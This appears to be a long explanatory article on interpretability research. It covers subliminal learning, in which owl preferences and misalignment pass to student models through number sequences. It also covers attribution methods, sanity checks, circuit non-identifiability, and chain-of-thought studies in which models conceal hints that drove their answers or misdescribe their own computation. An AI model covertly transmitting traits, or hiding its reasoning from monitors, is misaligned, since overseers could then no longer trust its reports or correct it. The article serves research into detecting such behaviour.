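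Some of the basic measurements are also shaky. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different AI judge or threshold. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples also seemed to correct a model almost at once. The researchers then noticed that the good and bad examples differed in length. After they removed that difference, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

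### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

In the experiments described so far, a person reading the training data could see that something was wrong with the answers. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a case, which they call subliminal learning, where a reader would notice nothing wrong. They circulated the work in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes the main experiment. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had this "teacher" write sequences of numbers. They removed any references to owls and trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students taught by a neutral teacher.

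Misalignment also passed through numbers, even after the researchers had filtered out those with sinister associations, such as 666 and 911, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026).

DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* reports that traits did not pass between models with different foundations, or to a model that was only shown the teacher's output rather than trained on it. The effect therefore seems to depend on how training changes the weights, and not on a coded message about owls in the numbers, which another kind of model might have been able to read.

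A model with only two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose both weights, a and b, start at 1. The model's answer to a number question is a + 3b, and its liking for owls is 2a + b. The teacher is a copy of the model whose weights have moved to 1.2 and 1.1, so its liking for owls is higher. The student starts from the original weights and trains only to match the teacher's number answer. Gradient descent changes b three times as much as a, because b affects that answer three times as much.

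| | a | b | Number answer | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Teacher | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Student after training | 1.05 | 1.15 | 4.5 | 3.25 |

The student now likes owls more, although its training never mentioned them. In a different model, the weights would have different effects. If that model's liking for owls were a − b, the same training on numbers would lower it from 0 to −0.1.

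Cloud's team gave a general argument showing that, under suitable conditions, a student model moves towards a teacher that began with the same weights. This result doesn't guarantee that any particular preference will transfer.

### What carries the preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that, in two open models, an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations mostly in one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, its students picked up almost no preference for cats. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of its preference disappeared.

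Their account also predicts which preferences will transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tested in one model, adding the direction to the model's activations did not make it favour the animal, and student models did not pick up those preferences from numbers either. The account also suggests why preferences do not pass easily between different models. Pushing a model's activations towards cats changes the numbers it writes in ways that are largely specific to that model.

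Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the phenomenon was general. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they point out that experiments on open models had used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of additional ones. Preferences passed best when this set was medium-sized, and not at all when the researchers trained every weight in the model.

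The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. A student model trained with an instruction that began "You are Qwen" mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the same instruction came before the question, but in 13% without it, not far above the untrained model's 9%.

Later work soon contradicted the claim about LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites Feng's finding that preferences transfer with additions of every size once researchers tune the other settings. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo then transferred a preference while training every weight of a small model.

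Tang and colleagues also tested the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must start from the same weights. They trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows the share of students that favoured their teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical gain among those students.

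| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is usually small without one. These models had far fewer weights than a commercial chatbot and had not been trained to hold conversations.

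The student may pick up the preference partly from how often each number occurs. In the same experiments, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only those frequencies. These sequences still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another. Earlier researchers had found that similar scrambling largely eliminated the effect in chat models, so the preference may not transfer in the same way in every model.

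In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026), Long and Paulo changed which animal a model named as its favourite without using a teacher. They generated lists of random numbers between 0 and 999 and estimated how much training on each number would push the model towards naming a chosen animal. Then they trained the model on the lists, skipping some of the numbers that pushed it away from that animal. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those built by the same recipe from different random starting weights. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and write that they are unsure why it works, although they can list exactly which numbers they left out.

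## When an explanation is true to the model

How readily people accept an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is true of the model. People can easily believe that fine-tuning turned a model into a villain, and just as easily that training has its strongest effects on inputs similar to the training data. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output.

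An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose developers collect the reasons people give for their decisions and train a second program to write similar reasons for a model's outputs. The reasons will sound human, but nothing connects them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

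An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the explanation for one positive label is that the review was more than 200 words long. Most people wouldn't take that explanation seriously. But if cutting the review to 199 words reliably changes the label, and changing its opinions doesn't, the explanation is faithful.

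People therefore can't test faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better by trusting the answers that came with highlighted words, even though those words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

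Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the computation. It is more useful to know how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. But researchers still disagree about how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open problem because the available measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

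### Explaining an output after the fact

Several methods that are older and cheaper than attribution graphs explain an output by scoring the parts of the input.

A saliency map does this for pictures. In the simplest version, software calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's score for its answer, such as "bird". It then shows the results as an image with the most influential pixels brightest.

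LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", builds a simple substitute that imitates the model near one input. The software makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Suppose a lender's model multiplies an applicant's income, in tens of thousands of pounds, by their years in the same job. An applicant with an income of 3 and 4 years in the job scores 12. Near that point, a good substitute is:

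score = 12 + 4 × (change in income) + 3 × (change in years)

If the income is 3.1 and the years are 4.1, the substitute gives 12.7 and the model gives 12.71. If they are 6 and 8, the substitute gives 36 and the model gives 48. The substitute explains the first applicant's score well, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the lender's general policy.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. To explain a model, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this output and the model's average output. The software reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. Since this can depend on the order, it averages over every order:

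credit for an input = average over all orders of (expected output once the input is known − expected output just before)

To calculate an expected output when some inputs are still hidden, the researcher has to decide what values the hidden inputs might have. That decision can change which inputs get credit for the output.

### Two answers to which input mattered

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x1 and x2 are always equal, and are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. For the input to be explained, (1, 1), the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so there is a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

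Interventional Shapley values fix the known inputs and draw the hidden ones from the data, ignoring any connection between the two. Conditional Shapley values use the known inputs to infer the hidden ones.

| Known inputs | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The variants differ only when x2 alone is known. In the interventional variant, x1 could still be 0 or 1, so learning x2 changes nothing. x1 therefore gets all the credit in both orders, averaging 0.5, and x2 gets 0. In the conditional variant, learning that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is 1 too. Whichever input comes first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.25.

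Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result a mistake, because the model never uses x2. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that both variants are meaningful. The interventional credits describe the model, and the conditional credits describe the data, in which x2 is as informative as x1. The question of which input mattered therefore has two correct answers, depending on whether it is about the model or the data.

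Chen and colleagues illustrate this with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The conditional variant still assigned importance to body mass index because it is correlated with the model's inputs. This misdescribes what the model calculates, but it could help someone who suspects that a model relies indirectly on a characteristic its developers excluded, such as race.

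For someone refused a loan, Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional variant. Using real loan data, they changed each applicant's inputs to average values, starting with the inputs given the most credit. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a model as simple as theirs, an input's interventional credit is the change in the score from setting that input to its average. It still shows why that variant is the right one for the applicant, since changing something the model doesn't use will not change the decision.

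They prefer the conditional variant for finding which genes affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. When several genes rise and fall together, a model may use only one of them, even though another may be the real cause. In a test with real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated response that depended on 40 of them, the conditional ranking found more of the 40.

The interventional variant has a drawback too. The software calculates its credits using cases such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1, which never occur in the data. This is harmless here, but a model whose training data included no two-year-olds weighing 90 kilograms might give an absurd output for one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected the interventional variant for risk management because such cases can lead to implausibly large credit for highly correlated inputs. It also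 cites a catalogue of at least four definitions of Shapley values for explaining models, so a report that gives "the Shapley values" without saying which ones is incomplete.

The interventional variant is better for faithful explanations because it never credits an input that the model doesn't use. Besides correctly calculated credit, people also want evidence that an explanation describes something the model learned. Such an explanation should not appear when researchers apply the same method to a network with random weights. It should predict what happens when they intervene, hold on inputs they didn't use to find it, and fit better than a stated rival explanation.

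### Comparing a model with a random network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the random-weight test for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They drew saliency maps for an image classifier, then replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

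Scrambling the network's layers altered the maps based on plain rates of change and those from a popular method called Grad-CAM. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative numbers while working backwards through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were scrambled. Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, but the pixels that counted for and against the answer no longer matched the original map.

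Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. A network can memorise such labels, but it does no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

These maps look convincing because they outline the object in the picture. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces very similar images. Some methods also multiply the rate at which the model's output changes with each pixel by that pixel's brightness. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the model's weights are, and the shape of the digit appears in every map.

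*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's result depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, even a good map may look much like a map from a random network, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects and trained models to label them by one particular object. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed from those for a random network. This is good evidence that the method's maps can reflect what a model has learned. But in the original experiments its maps barely changed when the model's learning was removed, so those maps were not evidence of what the model had learned.

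Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained them on language models of many sizes and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well for readability and reconstruction whether or not the language model had learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead froze part of the autoencoder at random values. On one test of how well small groups of features could identify a property, the partly frozen versions were only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones. These results show that good average scores are weak evidence that features are meaningful, though they don't prove that the features in trained models are meaningless. Experiments such as exchanging Texas for California provide much stronger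 evidence.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and reportedly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 spots has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond.

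*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and others, argues that many explanations of AI models are like that salmon's brain activity. Méloux and his co-authors gave random weights to BERT, a language model from Google, then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They found activations that seemed to track whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes this kind of error. In the harder cases, the pattern is real but has nothing to do with learning.

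To detect those cases, they compared a trained model with many random networks of the same design, using a standard statistical formula:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 7 of 100 random networks score as high as the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. If none do, p is about 0.01, which is strong evidence that training made a difference.

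They applied this to probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT identified positive reviews much better than guessing, but not clearly better than probes on 100 random versions of it. When identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers clearly beat those on the random versions.

A random network can do this well because its arithmetic preserves much of the information in its input. "Wonderful" and "terrible" begin as different lists of numbers, and the lists are usually still different after several random layers, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. In a test on place names with another language model, a probe could predict about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the lists before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the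 probe did clearly better on the trained model's last layers than on the random ones. Training therefore improved the probe's predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

BERT may still have learned something about opinions, despite the result for film reviews. The probes used a simple average of each review's activations, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, although it never became statistically clear. But the experiment shows why researchers need to state what they are comparing an explanation with. Doing better than guessing rules out very little, while a random network is a stricter comparison and a partly trained copy of the model can be stricter still. In the spider experiment, Anthropic tested a more specific alternative explanation, that the pattern for "spider" already contained the answer "8".

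### Predicting the effect of a change

A probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, so researchers also need to intervene on the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two common ways of doing this. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy activations from one input into the model's run on another and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In causal scrubbing, they replace activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and check whether the output stays the same.

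If someone claims that an activation records only whether a number is even, researchers could test this by replacing its value for 4 with its value for 10. If the model's answer changes, the activation carries some other information that the model uses.

Researchers often use these tests on a circuit, a part of a network that they think produces a particular behaviour. Few results are as clear-cut as those for OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. Circuits also often fail on new kinds of input, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. An explanation may fit the first set of examples by luck, so testing on new inputs is important even after a successful intervention.

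### Many explanations for one small network

More than one explanation can pass several of these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation.

The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduced the behaviour of an XOR network, then interpreted each one as a set of logical steps. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or roughly 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. They also worked in reverse, starting with possible procedures for computing XOR and looking for activations that matched the steps. This gave 159 ways of mapping a procedure onto the network. The number of explanations grew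 with the size of the network.

The explanations can conflict even though they all predict the right outputs. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both procedures give the right answer for all four input combinations, but only the first includes a step that detects whether both inputs are 1. Correct outputs therefore don't show whether the network has that step.

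Méloux and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability, because statisticians call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Some non-identifiability is trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding a part that has no effect on the output technically creates a new circuit, as does expressing the same activations in different coordinates. But many incompatible circuits remain even when researchers accept only circuits with no unnecessary parts.

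*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model has one input, 0 or 1, which two internal parts, A and B, both copy. The output is 1 if either copy is 1. Three circuits reproduce this behaviour: A alone, B alone, or both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. To break the tie, researchers can set the input to 0 and force one of the copies to be 1:

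| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts predicts correctly every time. In this case, a richer set of causal tests fully solves the problem, and the simplest explanation is wrong.

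Telling candidate explanations apart is harder in a large model, because nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them. Two incompatible explanations can pass the same interchange test. If researchers allow very complicated ways of matching a procedure to activations, they can even find a match in a random network.

Another reply is that people don't always need a unique explanation. Someone can predict the output of the two-copy model knowing only that it equals the input, but to stop the model from ever producing a 1, they must know about both copies, because disabling only one changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the right explanation depends on the purpose, but argues that once researchers have stated the purpose, the evidence should decide which explanations serve it. If several serve it equally well, researchers should report them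 all. This seems right, and it also answers people who think a network has one true mechanism, since they still need evidence to identify it.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem also affects larger networks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when looking for a circuit, all of them defensible, and concluded that the resulting evidence does not hold up when those choices change. The circuits were not interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same thing. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that seemed to explain language models' answers to ordinary questions, and tested every possible subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer, and less so when it was confident. A single circuit is therefore least trustworthy as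 an explanation when the model is unsure, and those may be the answers that people most want explained.

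## What a model's own account of its reasoning is worth

Researchers need hours to find the part of a network that produced an answer, and they may end up with several explanations that fit. Asking the model how it got its answer takes seconds, and the reply usually sounds sensible. How much to trust the reply depends on what kind of account it is and whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

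A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its final answer. The model rereads this text as it continues, so the working can affect the answer. In his interview with Mounk, Bau explains that models picked up the practice in reward-based training because writing some things down partway through helped them solve more problems. Since the reward was for solving the problem, the working didn't have to describe accurately how the model solved it.

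A justification that a user asks for after the model has answered can't have affected the answer. A report on internal states is a claim about the model's own activations, for example that the concept of bread is active in them.

### A sum explained the wrong way

The best-known false justification comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' 2025 work on attribution graphs. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the total, and the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5, since 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the only number in the low or middle nineties that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had added the numbers, it described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the one carries over to the tens. It mentioned nothing like the features that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*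 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares to entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60.

Carrying the one does give 95, so the justification is correct arithmetic, but it is a false account of what this network did. The mismatch is not very surprising. The model could learn to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, while it learned to do sums through whatever changes to its weights lowered the loss. Nothing in that process forces its explanation to match its method. Calling the justification a lie would also be a mistake, because the experiment doesn't show that the model had any way of finding out which method it had used.

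Models can also give wrong explanations of systems other than themselves. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave language models two engineering tasks. In one of them, the models often chose changes that worked but gave the wrong reason why.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers rarely know everything that caused a model's answer, so they can't check its chain of thought against a full list of causes. Instead they add one cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. When the model switches to that option, the hint presumably made the difference, so they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

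Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. The models then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons why the wrong option was correct.

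Those models are long out of date, and companies have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The study, which Young summarises in *Lie to Me* (2026), used six types of hint with questions from the standard tests MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. It counted a hint as used if the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present. Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

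Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relationship to the size of the model. It did depend on the type of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers whose chain of thought disclosed it |
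|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

Young's sixth hint, which moved the hinted option to the top of the list, rarely changed an answer. The models disclosed hints least often when the hints applied social pressure, which is also the kind ordinary users give by accident. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash is eczema, and adds that a pharmacist thought so, has given it a version of the professor hint.

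These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double its earlier 39%. Young thinks the difference comes from his more explicit hints, his broader standard for disclosure and possible changes to the model in the meantime. The scoring method also affects the results. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the chains of thought for the main results, but a second method, which searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For one Qwen model, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

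Young also compared the models' chains of thought with their final answers. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the instruction was to select one option, which doesn't call for explaining the choice. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

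Another weakness is that a model may switch to the hinted option by chance. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* ("CoT" means chain of thought), accounted for this by measuring how often each model chose that option without a hint. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several versions of Gemini, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly unaided. When data tags gave the wrong answer, every model chose it more often than it did without them. GPT-5.5 chose it without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain, while the excess for two of the open models was only 3 points. How easily a hint swayed a model didn't predict how often the model disclosed it. Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily swayed but had an average disclosure rate, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest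 disclosure rate although it was only moderately easy to sway.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that chains of thought can be unfaithful even on standard test questions, with no planted hints or other alterations. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, with different reasoning each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and argue for each answer.

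### Whether an account that omits a cause is false

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought alone, without further checks, does not explain a model's answer. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter, meaning that changing it could change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the written reasoning and not on some other motive. The text must include every critical cause of the conclusion. Finally, the steps should meet the usual standards of correct reasoning, but the authors apply this condition less strictly because the model's actual reasoning may have been flawed.

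A chain of thought that omits a decisive hint leaves out a critical cause of the model's answer. A chain of thought can also leave out part of the computation when there is no hint. In one example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It calculates the longest side as 16, then later uses the correct figure of 13 without noting any correction. Following the text literally would give a perimeter of 33, but the model answers 30, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text.

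Barez and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how language models work. A network does many things in parallel, often reaching the same result by several routes, while a text has to present one step after another. If researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12, because it has also memorised the answer.

They are worried because so many other researchers ignore this. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chains of thought, 21.7% had a method or safety argument that depended on the text being a faithful account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. The overall figure is an estimate because an AI model did most of the sorting, but the researchers checked the medical papers more carefully.

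Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of this argument. They say that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation leaves things out. To find out whether such a text still contributes to the answer, they separated two ways in which a hint could work:

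effect through the reasoning = P(question without hint, reasoning written with hint) − P(question without hint, reasoning written without hint)

direct effect = P(question with hint, reasoning written without hint) − P(question without hint, reasoning written without hint)

In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when neither the question nor the reasoning involves the hint. If pasting in reasoning that the model wrote under the hint's influence raises the probability from 10% to 45%, the hint's effect through the reasoning is 35 points. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the original reasoning raises it from 10% to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear effect through the reasoning in all three small models they tested, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

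This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is an honest explanation. If a model argues for option C because a professor favoured it, writing the argument makes the model more likely to answer C, but the argument leaves out why the model argued for C. A reader who wants to know what would have changed the answer needs to know about the professor's preference.

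Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. Among 16 attempts that ended in the hinted answer, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for a small Gemma model but below 50% for two Llama models. For hints in data tags, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention. The researchers take the first result to mean that much apparent unfaithfulness is actually incompleteness. They may be right, but a user normally reads only one attempt. The AI judge that looked for mentions was unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the texts that did. When the researchers repeated some of their other tests on texts without any of the hint's words, the conclusions held, but they don't report doing this for the 90% figure.

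Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a higher standard than people, who also give false reasons for what they do. They argue that, in important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas people often accept a chain of thought without any such check. They add that researchers may freely inspect a model's activations, which nobody may do to a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to check a chain of thought, but not to ignore it. Bau calls it "somewhat of a window" but says people should be somewhat skeptical of it because it is one more output of the network.

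### When a task is too long to do without writing

The case for trusting a chain of thought is strongest for long tasks. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it has to produce a token. If a calculation needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, distinguishing a chain of thought that rationalises an answer the model already has from one that does part of the computation. They argued that in the second case the relevant reasoning has to appear in the text.

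One test gave Gemini models hints that don't state the answer but give a rule for working it out. For example, the correct option might be the one whose number is the remainder when 7 × 23 is divided by 4, which is 1, since 161 is 40 × 4 + 1. The prediction was that a model would either ignore the hint or do the calculation in its chain of thought, where anyone can see it.

When Dhoot and colleagues repeated this with their 11 models, the prediction mostly held. Undisclosed use of the hints fell close to chance for most models, and GPT-5.5's excess dropped from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the complicated hints often, but almost always disclosed them. The clearest exception was a Qwen model with an excess of 17 points, though it had received a different kind of puzzle. The experiment doesn't settle whether a model ignores a complicated hint because it can't work it out silently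 or because it becomes less willing to use a hint once it has to spell it out.

Models differ in how much they can work out without writing it down. Dhoot and colleagues found that writing out the working raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at multiplying large numbers by 44 to 56 percentage points, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A chain of thought about the same multiplication could therefore be essential for one model and nearly optional for another. Models also disclosed many hints that they could have worked out silently. Across all the models and types of puzzle, undisclosed use of hints never exceeded 30%. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages this openness. If so, different training could remove it.

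Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the particular words may not matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless dots, apparently because the extra tokens let the network do more computation. In another experiment, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. So a gain in accuracy from writing doesn't show that a particular step mattered. Researchers also have to alter the step and see whether the answer changes, but the altered text may confuse the model simply because the model would never have written it.

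The two arguments largely concern different tasks. Most of the evidence against chains of thought comes from multiple-choice questions and short sums, which a model can often answer without writing anything. The argument from necessity covers long calculations, plans and proofs, and Barez and colleagues accept that the written steps may help produce the answer there. They recommend judging faithfulness task by task. Someone reading a model's 40-step calculation therefore has better reason to believe the steps than someone reading its explanation for preferring one job applicant to another. But a long task also contains short decisions, such as which method to try first, that the model can make without writing them down.

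These findings describe particular models and may not hold for later ones. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was less informative to monitors than before.

### Asking a model to notice a planted concept

To test whether a model can report on its internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) met this need by planting a concept himself. He told a Claude model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern that represents a word such as "bread" to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

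A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it had detected something, and named the right concept without having already written the word, since it could then have read the answer in its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with nothing planted, so it wasn't guessing. In one failed trial, the planted concept was the ocean, and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

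The successes are also narrower than they seem from the transcripts. The model often described how the thought felt, such as saying that it stood out unnaturally, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details. The model also did much worse without a description of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

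*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends the experiment to open-weight models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. The table gives its results alongside Lindsey's.

| Model | Noticed a planted concept | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
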